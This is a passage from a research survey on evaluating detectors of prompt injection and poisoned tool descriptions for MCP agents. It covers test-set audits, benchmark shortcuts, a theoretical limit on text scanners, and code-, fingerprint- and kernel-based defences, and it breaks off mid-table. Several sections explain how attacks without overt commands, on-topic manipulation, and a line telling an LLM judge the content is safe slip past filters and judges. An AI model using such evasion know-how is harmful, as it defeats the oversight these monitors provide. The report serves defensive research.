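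Surveys may also undercount malicious servers. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack, and ran Invariant Labs' MCP-Scan on them. The scanner detected only four, all with poisoned descriptions. Many of the other attacks may have left no trace in the descriptions, so this result doesn't measure the scanner's recall on tool poisoning, but it does show that a survey could find few malicious servers even if there were many.

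Researchers could remove the false alarms from a survey's count by reading the flagged descriptions by hand. To find attacks that the scanner missed, they would also have to inspect a random sample of the servers that passed. Even then, reading the descriptions might not be enough, because a false claim about a tool can look ordinary until someone checks what the tool does.

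## Audits of the test sets behind detection scores

To interpret a survey, readers need the scanner's recall and false-positive rate, which are both measured on test sets. A detector can score well on a test set without recognising malicious meaning. For example, Mattsson and colleagues' classifiers may have scored perfectly partly because they could tell apart the collections that supplied the malicious and benign texts. A detector that relies on differences in length, formatting or topic between collections may miss attacks from other sources.

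Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this effect on 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts. The classifiers learn from labelled examples, as trained text scanners do, but they read a language model's internal activations instead of the text. Fomin scored them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious text ranks above a randomly chosen benign one. The AUC was 0.996 when the training and test texts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when one whole dataset at a time was held out for testing. A separate classifier identified which dataset a text came from with 96.6% accuracy. When some datasets are entirely malicious and others entirely benign, a classifier can use such differences between datasets as a shortcut to the label. Fomin doesn't attribute the whole gap to such shortcuts, because disabling 14 features identified as shortcuts barely changed the score.

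Tests of truthfulness, which are closer to the problem of false claims, have the same weakness. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that six surface features separate correct from made-up answers in the HaluEval QA benchmark with an AUC of 0.973, without any fact-checking. The made-up answers are much longer than the correct ones.

Benign texts matter just as much. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) describe a detector with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.98 on texts like its training data, but it flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts they took from public collections. They chose these prompts to be difficult, so the rate doesn't estimate false alarms in everyday use. Training on additional hard examples nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts in the same style, but many remained on the prompts from public collections.

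### CASCADE and its layers

The most detailed audit of a test set for MCP attacks is *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş Turgut and Gümüş, 2026). The two researchers examine their own defence, CASCADE, which they first described in April 2026. By October they had rewritten the April paper as an audit based on the system's decision on every test record.

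CASCADE runs entirely on local hardware and has four parts:

- **Rules** look for known attack patterns.
- **A similarity check** compares the text's meaning with that of a fixed set of reference texts.
- **An optional review** passes some doubtful cases to Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters.
- **An output guard** looks for signs of leaked secrets, such as passwords and access keys, in what tools return.

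The system then allows the request, denies it or refers it to a human.

Abasıkeleş Turgut and Gümüş tested three configurations on 5,000 records (3,479 malicious and 1,521 benign): a rule engine alone, the pipeline without the Llama review, and the pipeline with it. The benign records include everyday questions, such as how to repair a cracked pipe, so none of the overall rates applies specifically to tool descriptions.

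The April version reported a recall of 61.05% and a false-positive rate of 6.06% for the layered system. The October version reports the same counts, 2,124 attacks caught and 92 false alarms, for the rule engine alone.

### Two false-positive rates from one run

The false-positive rate of a system with three possible decisions depends on whether a referral counts as an alarm. The table shows the rate both ways.

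| | Rules alone | Pipeline without review | Pipeline with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied | 2,216 | 51 | 1,543 |
| Referred to a human | 0 | 3,424 | 1,932 |
| Allowed | 2,784 | 1,525 | 1,525 |
| Recall, counting referrals | 61.05% | 94.77% | 94.77% |
| False-positive rate, counting referrals | 6.05% | 11.70% | 11.70% |
| Recall, denials only | 61.05% | 0.80% | 42.3% |
| False-positive rate, denials only | 6.05% | 1.51% | 4.73% |

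The pipeline's 94.77% recall and 1.51% false-positive rate are both genuine, but they come from different ways of counting, so quoting them together would be misleading. Neither rate shows that the pipeline without review referred 68.5% of all requests to a human, which would make it unusable in most settings.

The 1.51% also has little to do with detecting attacks. The output guard, which was meant for tool results, stopped all 23 benign requests that the pipeline denied. The pipeline instead gave the guard the first 100 characters of each input, and the guard reacted to words such as "password". One denied request was a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

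Most of the correct denials were accidental too. The pipeline denied 28 malicious requests, 24 of them among the first 48 requests, while a component that sets the thresholds was still warming up. When 12 of those 24 texts appeared again later in the run, the pipeline referred them instead of denying them, so the order of the records affected the result.

Adding the Llama review did not change the rates that count referrals. The review took about 2.5 seconds per case on 1,628 cases and turned 1,492 referrals into denials, 1,443 of which were for malicious requests. Llama judged another 90 cases harmless, but the system's policy didn't allow it to release any of them. Its judgment was correct for 57 of them and wrong for 33.

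### Wrappers that reveal the label

Developers often enlarge a test set by placing existing texts in templates. In CASCADE's collection, 3,281 of the 5,000 records (65.6%) are texts inside one of five fixed wrappers, which imitate an exchange between a user, an agent and a tool. Four wrappers appear only around malicious texts, and each contains its own attack marker. The fifth is neutral and appears only around benign texts.

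A program could therefore classify all the wrapped records without reading the texts inside. Abasıkeleş Turgut and Gümüş calculated that a rule flagging only records that began with one of the four malicious wrappers would have 72.84% recall and no false alarms. The rule engine, with its 93 patterns, had lower recall and some false alarms.

Most of the original texts were also in the collection without a wrapper, so the same text could be compared in both forms. Among 2,493 malicious pairs, the pipeline flagged 86.0% of the texts without the wrapper and 98.0% with it. Among 747 benign pairs, it flagged 21.2% without the wrapper and 3.2% with it. The wrapper therefore moved decisions towards the correct label in both groups.

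Of the 139 false alarms that disappeared, 22 did so because the benign wrapper hid words like "password" from the output guard. The wrapper is 96 characters long and fills almost all of the 100 characters that the guard reads.

Removing exact duplicates, a common precaution, would not have exposed the problem.

| Records | Rules: recall | Rules: false-positive rate | Pipeline: recall | Pipeline: false-positive rate |
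|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 61.05% | 6.05% | 94.77% | 11.70% |
| One copy of each text (3,649) | 60.53% | 6.01% | 94.63% | 12.20% |
| Distinct texts without a wrapper (1,255) | 43.48% | 6.01% | 85.84% | 21.13% |

A flag from the pipeline raises the odds that a text is malicious about eightfold on the full collection but only about fourfold on the unwrapped texts.

Even some of the unwrapped texts weren't new to the system. Of the 561 distinct reference texts in the similarity check, 412 appear word for word in the test collection. Among unwrapped malicious records, recall was 92.4% for texts in the reference set and 83.2% for the rest. The lower figure is the safer guide to performance on unfamiliar attacks, although the comparison doesn't prove that the overlap caused the difference.

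### CASCADE's apparent success on "semantic attacks"

The collection labels 1,780 of its malicious records as semantic attacks. The rule engine flagged 52.5% of them, and the pipeline flagged 92.8%. The audit gives several reasons to doubt that this difference is evidence that comparing meanings can catch attacks that fixed phrases miss, possibly including descriptions without an overt command.

The label came from the collections that supplied the records, and CASCADE's test set never defines it. The April paper illustrates the category with a polite request to forget all previous instructions, which this report classes as an overt command in well-known phrasing. The audit does not show how many of the 1,780 records, if any, mislead only through false claims.

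Only 945 of the 3,479 malicious records have no wrapper, so at least 835 of the semantic attacks (47%) must have a wrapper whose own attack marker gives them away.

The improvement from 52.5% to 92.8% also doesn't measure what the similarity check adds, because the pipeline uses a different, much more sensitive rule module from the engine tested alone. By itself, that module would flag 83.5% of all malicious records and 52.7% of all benign ones. The later stages added some detections but mostly cleared the module's false alarms.

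Nearly all the flags were referrals. The pipeline without review denied only 28 malicious requests of any kind, so it blocked at most 1.6% of the semantic attacks. Those attacks made up half of all the malicious records but 129 of the 182 that the pipeline allowed.

### Training data that resembles the test

Some texts appeared verbatim in both CASCADE's reference set and its test set. A detector can also gain an advantage by training on texts of the same form as the test texts, even if the attacks are new. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) studied this with fifteen detectors and two LLM judges. The texts were tool outputs (the data a tool returns after a call), along with emails, tables and coding answers from BIPIA, an older benchmark of planted instructions.

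Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two collections of agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without any attack, so that the outputs were certain to be benign. Liu then planted attacks in the same data and replayed the calls to see which outputs changed. The table gives results for five of the detectors. False alarms are measured at each detector's default threshold, and detection rates at a threshold that allows 1% false positives on the same collection.

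| Detector | Benign outputs flagged: AgentDojo / τ-bench | Attacks caught: BIPIA / AgentDojo / τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% / 11.0% | 95.1% / 2.1% / 52.7% |
| Protect AI, second version | 30.1% / 66.9% | 0.7% / 0.5% / 10.1% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% / 93.1% | 4.9% / 23.4% / 18.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 0.6% / 0.0% | 10.4% / 69.4% / 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% / 0.7% | 37.7% / 82.2% / 100.0% |

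PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA and nearly the worst on AgentDojo. Its published training data explains the difference. The data includes 1,116 BIPIA inputs, among them 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA reserved for training. Liu used the other half for the main test, and none of its attacks appear in PIGuard's training data. But the attacks in both halves have the same style and appear in the same kinds of emails and tables, so the test still closely resembled the training data. Adding the training half back to the test raised PIGuard's detection rate only from 95.1% to 97.9%.

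Training on an attack's exact words didn't help PIGuard detect it in unfamiliar text. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. It caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine. Horizon-Labs, which scored highest on both collections of agent tasks, was trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions. Liu found no exact copies of the test attacks in the training sources examined, but the search couldn't rule out paraphrases.

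The fifteen detectors' false-positive rates on benign outputs ranged from 0% to over 90%. PIGuard scored a message confirming a password change as almost certainly an attack. The detectors' rankings on AgentDojo and τ-bench were similar for false-positive rate but not for detection rate.

The tests here used tool outputs, which are usually records, lists or confirmations, so an instruction to the agent is more out of place in them than in tool descriptions. The planted attacks were also explicit instructions, so the detection rates don't measure detection of false claims. Dai and colleagues found that Protect AI's classifier flagged at most 1.3% of benign tool descriptions, far below its false-positive rates on tool outputs here, though the two tests may have used different versions of the classifier. A false-positive rate measured on one kind of text therefore doesn't reliably predict the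 rate on another.

### Attacks collected in the wild and attacks made to order

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows that real attacks can make a badly misleading test set when most of them come from a few people. The paper covers attacks hidden in skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. Of its 3,944 malicious skills, 703 came from public sources, and a language model generated nearly all the others to cover 108 combinations of method, harm and hiding place.

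| Detector | Recall on all 3,944 skills | Recall on the 703 real ones |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% |
| Snyk's Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner with an LLM | 92.7% | 98.2% |

VirusTotal's recall differs by 66 percentage points between the two sets. Of the real skills, 81% came from two accounts and 86.6% delivered malware. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware, but at most 16.7% in each of the three other categories large enough to compare. A test on real attacks alone would have ranked it above Tencent's scanner.

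The full set isn't a neutral standard either, because Guo and colleagues decided how much of each attack to include. They admitted a generated skill only if a trial run confirmed its malicious behaviour or, for attacks made purely of instructions, if the agent recognised and refused it. Attacks that left the agent's behaviour apparently normal didn't qualify, so the set may over-represent noticeable attacks relative to subtle ones.

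This affects one of the study's more encouraging results, that Sentry's Skill Scanner, running with Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 97.6% of the attacks made purely of instructions. It also flagged 23.4% of the benign skills. These figures come from the detailed results, whereas the abstract reports that the strongest detector collapses on prompt injection. The scanner's result supports using an LLM judge to find planted instructions in a long document more than it supports using one to find a false claim in a short tool description.

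The study also adds to the conflicting evidence on DataSentinel, which flagged 3,979 of 4,000 benign skills. That agrees with Dai and colleagues' finding that it flags most benign tool descriptions, although skills are much longer and include code. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 31% of the benign skills and only 26% of the malicious ones, although it raised almost no false alarms on Liu's tool outputs.

### When an attack's authors run the test

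GRAFT and ContextLeak each wrote their own malicious descriptions, picked the benign ones and set up the detectors. Papers testing their own defence benefit from high detection rates, and papers presenting an attack benefit from low ones. A misconfigured detector can look like one that an attack has defeated. Only GRAFT guarded against this, by also running its detectors on overt commands.

The number of descriptions can also overstate how much evidence a test provides. Grouping each text with its copies and wrapped versions reduces CASCADE's 5,000 records to at most 1,286 independent groups. GRAFT and ContextLeak call for similar caution because each study used a single method to produce all its malicious text.

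Still, the flaws these audits found mostly inflate detectors' scores. A revealing wrapper or familiar training data can explain a high score, but not why several existing detectors missed nearly every attack. The audits therefore cast more doubt on results such as MCP-Guard's high accuracy on its designers' own test set than on the failures against GRAFT.

Abasıkeleş Turgut and Gümüş derive a ten-item reporting checklist from their audit. These are the recommendations that matter most for tests on tool descriptions:

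- **State what counts as an alarm.** Researchers should report how many texts a system allowed, referred and denied. This applies directly to MCPScan and its "suspect" label.
- **Separate results by source.** A combined figure can hide large differences between original texts and texts made from templates.
- **Give both classes the same templates.** Each derived text should also carry a link to its original, so that others can compare the two.
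- **Test a baseline that can't see the content.** For CASCADE, this was the rule that read only the wrapper. For tool descriptions, a classifier that knew only their length would be a useful equivalent.
- **Publish every decision.** With the individual verdicts, other researchers could check whether the 14 GRAFT descriptions that detectors caught were the ones that still contained commanding words.

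## Why the absence of a command defeats these filters

The most likely reason detectors missed nearly every description without an overt command is that they look mainly for signs of an order unrelated to the tool's job. Some harmful descriptions lack those signs. Honest descriptions also state requirements, recommend a tool and request data, so a threshold low enough to catch the harmful ones would flag honest ones too. This argument is strong for the filters in use today, but it doesn't show that every reader of the text would miss these attacks.

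### What current filters react to

Researchers who study these attacks mostly agree that filters depend on finding explicit commands. Jia and colleagues designed ContextLeak to exploit this, and Ye and colleagues write that existing defences mainly detect anomalous instructions. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a new detector from the group behind ContextLeak, goes further and states that existing detectors typically treat any text containing an instruction as malicious.

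Their own results contradict this for Prompt Guard 2. It missed 70% to 100% of the malicious tool results in their eight test domains, although all of these contained instructions. It also flagged almost none of the harmless results, half of which contained legitimate instructions. A detector that reacted to every instruction would have caught all the malicious results and flagged at least half of the harmless ones.

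*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested what such classifiers react to, using orders with harmful or harmless wording, each presented alone and inside an ordinary document. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model gave harmless-sounding orders an average attack probability of 0.001 alone and 0.005 in a document, compared with 0.105 and 0.072 for harmful-sounding orders. The model thus responded more to harmful content than to the presence of an order, though weakly to both.

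Protect AI's classifier scored the harmless-sounding orders 0.523 on their own but only 0.070 inside a document. Length didn't cause the drop, since the order scored 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text around it but 0.600 with the same amount of neutral padding.

More accurately, current filters react to surface features of past attacks, most importantly a command that is out of place in the text. This strengthens the argument, because if ordinary text can hide a command from a classifier, a description with no command gives the classifier even less to detect. However, Biswas's documents were emails and tables, so extending the result to tool descriptions is an inference.

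### How harmful content becomes part of the specification

Dai and colleagues attribute GRAFT's success to where it places the harmful content. Older attacks add a command to an otherwise honest description. The command has nothing to do with the user's task, so a defence can find and remove it. GRAFT puts the attacker's value into the explanation of how the tool works, where it reads as part of the specification that agents are supposed to follow.

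Before each tool call, a defence called Firewall uses a language model to compare the tool's inputs with the user's task and the tool's description, and to remove whatever seems unjustified. The model removed a harmful value and restored the file the user had asked for when a command had introduced that value, but kept the same value when the description presented it as normal. On MCPTox, Firewall reduced the success rate of the "ignore previous" version from 75.0% to 13.1%, but GRAFT's only from 88.0% to 64.0%. Firewall is less effective against GRAFT partly because it relies on the suspect description to decide what is justified.

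In another experiment, Dai and colleagues trained an agent to prefer calls that matched the user's request over calls that contained the attacker's value. On new cases, GRAFT's success rate fell from 84.4% to 37.8%, so the description and the request together must have contained information that the agent could learn to use. This suggests that they go too far in calling the harmful value "indistinguishable from a legitimate specification".

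The training lowered the agent's score for choosing the right tool on tasks without an attack from 93.3% to 78.0%. This drop is consistent with an overlap between harmful and honest descriptions, although the agent may simply have learned to give all descriptions less weight.

### What honest descriptions share with harmful ones

Honest developers have good reasons to include the same kinds of text that malicious descriptions contain. A tool that opens support tickets may need the conversation so far, and a file tool may work only in one fixed folder. Useful guidance triggered the false alarms on Context7's note about the order of two steps and on descriptions that point to a neighbouring tool.

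Tool outputs can also contain legitimate instructions. The AlignSentinel paper gives the example of a grammar checker that advises an agent to simplify complex sentences or use the active voice. The advice is phrased as a command, and the agent calls the tool to get advice it can follow.

The same sentence can be harmless or harmful depending on the user's request. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) describe a document containing an instruction to send the completed report to a certain address. If the user has told the agent to carry out the document's instructions, this one is legitimate. If the user only wants a summary, the agent should report the instruction but not act on it.

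A filter raises false alarms when it relies on features that honest and harmful tool descriptions share. Other features of the text might still distinguish them.

### Two tools with the same description

A malicious tool and a harmless one can have identical descriptions, in which case no filter can tell them apart from the text alone. Suppose two translation tools have the same name, inputs and description, which truthfully says that the tool translates a text into a chosen language. Both return the same translation, but one deletes the text and the other sells a copy of it.

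A text scanner receives identical input for both tools, so it must treat them alike. Flagging them raises a false alarm on the benign tool, and passing them misses the malicious one. An LLM judge may answer differently from one run to the next, but it flags both tools with the same probability p. Its recall and false-positive rate on such pairs therefore both equal p, however capable the model is.

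Researchers have already built such pairs. In King and colleagues' test collection, 52 malicious servers listed exactly the same text as their honest originals.

Copying an honest description limits what the attacker can gain, though. The dishonest translator receives only texts that users would have given to the honest one, and agents have no reason to choose it more often. An attacker who uses the description to obtain a private key, or to win more calls than an equally good competitor, has to write something different, which a scanner might detect.

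### A limit on every text scanner

Most cases lie between identical and completely different texts. Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. For any set of texts E, one can compare the probability that a harmful description belongs to E with the probability that an honest one does. The total variation distance is the largest difference that any set produces:

TV = max over E of | P(E | harmful) − P(E | honest) |

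It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common.

The texts that a scanner flags form one such set. The scanner's recall is the probability that a harmful description falls in the set, and its false-positive rate is the probability that an honest one does. It follows that

recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV

The limit applies to any rule, classifier or LLM judge, existing or future, that evaluates each tool from its text. A randomized scanner averages over several sets, so it can't exceed the limit either.

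Similar reasoning is familiar from research on recognising AI-written text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves a related limit on AUC, the ranking measure used in Fomin's audit. It holds for any two distributions:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

According to the paper, even a separation distance of 0.89 is too small for a detector to achieve recall above 90% with a false-positive rate below 1%.

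The following example uses invented figures and treats all descriptions of one kind as the same text. None of the descriptions contains an overt command.

| Kind of description | Harmful tools | Honest tools | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the job and nothing more | 10% | 50% | −40 |
| Adds a requirement or recommendation | 40% | 35% | +5 |
| Requests data that the job plausibly needs | 30% | 13% | +17 |
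| Requests data that the job doesn't need | 20% | 2% | +18 |

For a list like this, the total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. The sum is 80 points, so the distance is 0.40. The next table shows three possible scanners, with precision calculated for a collection in which 1% of tools are harmful.

| What the scanner flags | Recall | False-positive rate | Recall minus false-positive rate | Precision |
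|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for unneeded data | 20% | 2% | 18 points | 9% |
| All requests for data | 50% | 15% | 35 points | 3% |
| Everything except plain statements of the job | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 2% |

No scanner could catch 90% of these harmful tools without flagging at least half of the honest ones. Of the three scanners, the one that reaches the limit is the least useful, because its warnings are the least likely to be right. Detection is far easier when harmful descriptions contain overt commands. If 95% of them contained a foreign command and no honest description did, the distance would be at least 0.95, and a scanner that recognised those commands would catch 95% of the harmful tools without flagging any honest ones.

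The true distance for tool descriptions is hard to estimate because the number of possible texts is enormous. A large distance in a test set would also be weak evidence, since it could come from length or style, which attackers can change without giving up what they want.

Several descriptions from one maker can reveal more than a single one. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that if two distributions differ at all, enough independent samples from one source make reliable detection possible. Suppose each maker in the invented example publishes ten tools, either all harmful or all honest, with independent descriptions. Flagging every maker whose descriptions request unneeded data at least once would catch 89% of the harmful makers and 18% of the honest ones. Real descriptions from one maker are not independent, and a maker who only copies honest descriptions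 stays hidden no matter how many tools they publish.

### Missed now or undetectable from the text

Tests have shown that current filters miss these attacks, at least the filters that were tested. But an attack is impossible to detect from its text alone only where an honest tool could plausibly have the same text.

In Biswas's tests, an LLM judge usually scored attacks higher than clean documents but still missed most of them. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, examined documents with planted orders, such as to translate or encode the answer. Biswas had set its threshold on user prompts, allowing 1% false positives there. The judge's AUC on the documents was 0.909, but 80.5% of the attacks scored below that threshold, so it missed them.

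By the formula above, an AUC of 0.909 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.57, ignoring sampling error. The judge's recall minus its false-positive rate was 0.19, so a better detector or threshold could have achieved a much larger difference on the same documents. But these attacks were overt orders, so the result doesn't show that false claims are equally easy to separate.

For descriptions without a command, the answer depends on what the attacker needs the text to achieve.

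| What the description contains | Could an honest tool have the same text? | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| A file reader with a credentials file as its fixed input | Hardly | The text itself |
| A weather tool that requires the whole conversation | Hardly | The text itself |
| A support-ticket tool that requires the conversation | Yes | What the tool does with it |
| A currency tool that promises live rates | Yes | Whether the promise is true |
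| A translator with an ordinary description | Yes | What the tool does with the text |

Some of the descriptions in the GRAFT and ContextLeak tests probably resemble the first two rows, because the attackers wanted sensitive files or private context. A judge could catch such cases by checking whether the tool's job needs each fixed value and each piece of data. PromptArmor, which missed almost all of ContextLeak's tools, instead checks whether a text contains an injection, and a plausible request for data may well not count as one.

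Checking whether a tool needs the data it requests would cause some false alarms too, because honest developers also collect unnecessary data. The harmless weather tool in *MCP-Shield*'s sample report might fail this check because of its optional "feedback" and "debug" inputs.

No judge that has only the text can recognise the cases in the other three rows. Ye and colleagues argue that recognising misleading claims in general requires working out whether the description matches the program, which they consider difficult even for experts unless they inspect the code carefully.

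### The case for comparing intent with the task

If filters fail because they look at wording, an obvious remedy is to look at meaning. Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025), in *PromptSleuth*, argue that attackers can rephrase an order endlessly but always have the same aim, which is to add a task that nobody authorised. Their detector therefore ignores the phrasing and compares tasks:

1. A language model summarises the application's system prompt as one or more tasks of two to five words each, such as "email management". It does the same for the incoming text.
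2. The model labels each pair of authorised and incoming tasks as related or unrelated.
3. The detector groups the related tasks and raises an alarm if an incoming task is left outside.

A request to send an access token is unrelated to email management, however the attacker words it. The method should catch Invariant Labs' adding tool for the same reason.

With GPT-5-mini as the model, PromptSleuth's false-positive and false-negative rates were both below 0.1% on its designers' benchmark, and 2.4% and 3.4% on AgentDojo. In the same AgentDojo test, PromptArmor missed 11.7% of the attacks, far more than its own designers had reported, and DataSentinel missed 48.8%. PromptSleuth's results depend on how well the model summarises. With GPT-4.1-mini, the false-positive rate on the PromptSleuth benchmark rose to 14.5% because the model misclassified parts of the data as tasks.

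AlignSentinel also compares a text with the task, but it uses a model's attention, the internal weights that link each token to earlier ones. A small classifier uses the attention between a tool's result and the user's request to sort the result into one of three classes: an instruction that conflicts with the request, an instruction that serves it, or no relevant instruction. Average error rates were at or below 5% with each of three underlying models. The separate class for helpful instructions addresses a weakness of older detectors because it lets a tool give guidance without triggering an alarm.

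### Where the comparison breaks down

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method struggles when the attack stays within the task. Booking the most expensive hotel is nearly the same task as booking the cheapest, but a user who asked for the cheapest would object. Short summaries make this worse. "Read file" describes a call correctly whether the file is a project report or a private key, so the summary may omit which file the call reads, the one detail that matters in an attack like GRAFT.

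Tool descriptions pose a further problem because the comparison needs a trustworthy statement of the task. PromptSleuth gets one from the application's owner. But a scanner that examines a tool at installation has only the maker's statement of the tool's job, because the user hasn't asked for anything yet. The currency tool's promise of live rates fits that stated job, so the comparison wouldn't flag it.

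AlignSentinel's tests don't fill this gap. They placed each tool's description in the system prompt, on the trusted side of the comparison, and looked for attacks in user prompts and tool results. A false claim also gives no instruction, so the closest fit among the detector's three classes would be the one for plain information, which is treated as benign.

Chang and colleagues illustrate the general difficulty with an agent asked to summarize an invoice. An attack that replaces the summary with an advertisement is off-topic, but one that makes the agent report a lower total is on-topic, and a detector has to distinguish it from the invoice's legitimate content. On-topic attacks may also be scarce in the benchmarks on which detectors score well. Chang and colleagues compared nine prompt injection benchmarks and included one of them, AgentPI, partly because the others had fewer attacks that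 stay on topic or change only the content of an action.

*DIBench* (2026), a study of agents that operate mobile apps, found the same pattern. Detectors caught almost all attacks that openly tried to override the task, but they struggled with weaker signals that steered the agent while it was still doing the task.

Attackers can also exploit judges that understand language by addressing them directly. When Biswas added a sentence telling the classifier that the content was safe, the LLM judge's miss rate rose from 70.8% to 80.9%, but the larger Prompt Guard 2 model's miss rate fell from 55.7% to 4.3%. An attacker who tries to persuade a judge this way thus adds an overt command, which older filters may catch.

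*AgentTracer* (2026) starts from the user's request instead of relying on the tool maker's account. It turns the request into a set of steps, each with a permitted operation and target, and compares the agent's tool calls with them. This could expose a call that opens a private key when the user asked for a report. But requests usually state a goal and few details, a difficulty the paper acknowledges. A user who asks for the current exchange rate has authorised a call to a currency tool, and nothing in that call shows that the rate is a day old.

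## What evidence from outside the description adds

Someone who reads the currency tool's code might discover that its rates are a day old. Researchers have tested defences that use the code and several other kinds of evidence from outside the description.

| Evidence | When the defence uses it | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's source code | At installation | Code that is open to inspection |
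| A fingerprint of the approved description | Whenever the client fetches the tool list | A record from the time of approval |
| The tool's requests to the operating system | After the session, in the published test | Control of the machine that runs the tool |
| The agent model's attention | Before each call runs | Access to the model's internals |
| The user's request and earlier results | Before each call runs | Extra model queries |

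### Writing a new description from the code

TRUSTDESC, the system that Ye and colleagues built, keeps the maker's description away from the agent altogether. It writes a replacement from the source code in three steps:

1. **Isolating the tool's code.** Tools on one server often share functions. TRUSTDESC finds the function that starts the tool, follows every call it makes, and has a language model remove code that the tool never reaches. On one server, a shared function can filter research papers by year, but the search tool never supplies a year. If that code stayed in, a model might claim that the tool filters by year.
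2. **Writing the description.** The system deletes the programmers' comments, cuts function and variable names to 20 characters and strips promotional words from them. A language model then writes a summary, a list of functions and an input schema from the remaining code.
3. **Testing the claims.** A model turns each testable statement into a task, an agent tries the task with the tool, and an LLM judge compares the log with the statement. One draft claimed that a spreadsheet tool adds a missing equals sign to formulas. The trial run ended in an error, so TRUSTDESC corrected the description.

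Ye and colleagues applied this method to seven published attacks, five with explicit instructions and two with only misleading claims. None of the planted instructions or biased terms appeared in the new descriptions. They checked this by reading the descriptions and did not report attack success rates for these tools. For the explicit attacks, the design almost guarantees this result, because the tool maker's wording never reaches the agent. The misleading claims were mild, using terms such as "useful" and "AI-friendly". Removing them in two cases out of two is compatible with a true removal rate as low as 16%.

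Ye and colleagues ran another experiment that is more relevant to tools that only look better than they are. They made inferior copies of 12 tools and let an agent choose between each original and its copy, using generated descriptions of both. The agent chose the copy 18.8% of the time when it lacked one feature and 41.6% of the time when it lacked only security checks, compared with 50% by chance. Generated descriptions therefore help an agent notice a missing feature but do much less to reveal a missing safeguard. The experiment didn't include the makers' own descriptions, so it doesn't show how much the generated ones improved the choice.

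Replacing the original descriptions with generated ones doesn't seem to make tools harder to use. Across 208 tasks with 52 real tools, an agent succeeded on 84.1% with the original descriptions and 87.7% with the generated ones, the latter averaged over the four models that wrote them. Many of the originals were poor, and only 16 of the 52 were complete and detailed. Generating each description with Gemini 3 Flash cost about 1.3 cents and took 26 seconds, and this happens only once, at installation.

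TRUSTDESC would probably remove the currency tool's claim of live rates, because it discards claims it can't test. But if the tool gets its rates from a remote service, the code won't show how often that service updates them. A support-ticket tool whose code uses the conversation would still request it, whatever the maker does with the text later.

The system also needs source code and assumes that the code isn't overtly malicious, a case Ye and colleagues leave to malware scanners. They dropped eight of the 20 servers they sampled for testing because these were remote or required paid accounts, so the system may be unable to check a large share of real servers.

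### Fingerprinting the approved version

Invariant Labs recommended fingerprinting tool descriptions to defend against rug pulls, in which a server changes a description after the user has approved it. A client can use the fingerprint to detect the change and ask the user to review the description again. This works equally well for false claims and overt commands because fingerprinting doesn't interpret the text.

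The fingerprint only detects changes to the description, so it can't show whether the first version was malicious. If the currency tool's description included the promise of live rates from the start, the fingerprint will match every day. It also stays the same when a server changes its code but not its description. Honest updates change the fingerprint just as malicious ones do, so somebody has to review each change.

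Tool makers can also sign their descriptions cryptographically, so a client can confirm where a description came from and that nobody altered it on the way. Jamshidi and colleagues combined signatures with an LLM that vets descriptions and with simple rules. Abasıkeleş Turgut and Gümüş report that the full combination raised false positives to 21.6% and lowered task success from 93.5% to 78.4%. The vetting and the rules probably caused most of both changes, since a valid signature is no reason to block an honest tool.

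### Recording what the tool's process does

A program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or contact another computer. King and colleagues recorded these requests by running each agent session in its own container, an isolated environment, and attaching a standard tracing program, which logged about 3,500 events per session.

Their best-performing classifier on tampered servers was Llama-3.1-8B, a language model they fine-tuned to label sessions as malicious or benign. Its input is a summary of the log, not the tool's description. The summary contains the number of requests of each type, the number of different files, the network addresses the session contacted and the names of its temporary files. The model flags a session if it gives "malicious" a probability of at least one half.

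In the test where Cisco's rules missed 615 of 731 malicious sessions, this classifier caught 602 of the 615. It missed 14 malicious sessions overall and flagged 2.6% of the 1,140 non-malicious sessions. It therefore missed at most 14 sessions from the 52 servers whose descriptions were identical to honest ones.

The comparison favours the classifier, though, because it had trained on other sessions with the same types of attack, while Cisco's rules were ready-made. At most 82 tampered servers produced all 731 malicious sessions, so the training data probably included sessions with the same servers as the test.

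Some of the signal may also be an artefact of the experiment. For safety, King and colleagues had their attacks send data to network addresses reserved for documentation, which ordinary software has little reason to contact, and they gave the classifier the full addresses. In a separate test on types of attack absent from training, the classifier's AUC was 0.922, but it fell to 0.759 when they hid external addresses and most temporary file names in both training and testing. The classifier clearly relied on these details, though the lower figure may be too pessimistic because real addresses can be legitimate evidence.

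Another detector suggests that the method doesn't depend entirely on them. It used only numerical features, such as counts, from the kernel log, the tool list and the agent's transcript. It caught 566 of the 615 sessions that Cisco's rules missed, with a false-positive rate of 3.8%.

How well the kernel log works depends on the attack. The table gives the average AUC of ten detectors for three types of attack. "Application" means the tool list, the user's prompt and the agent's transcript.

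| Type of attack | Application only | Kernel only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
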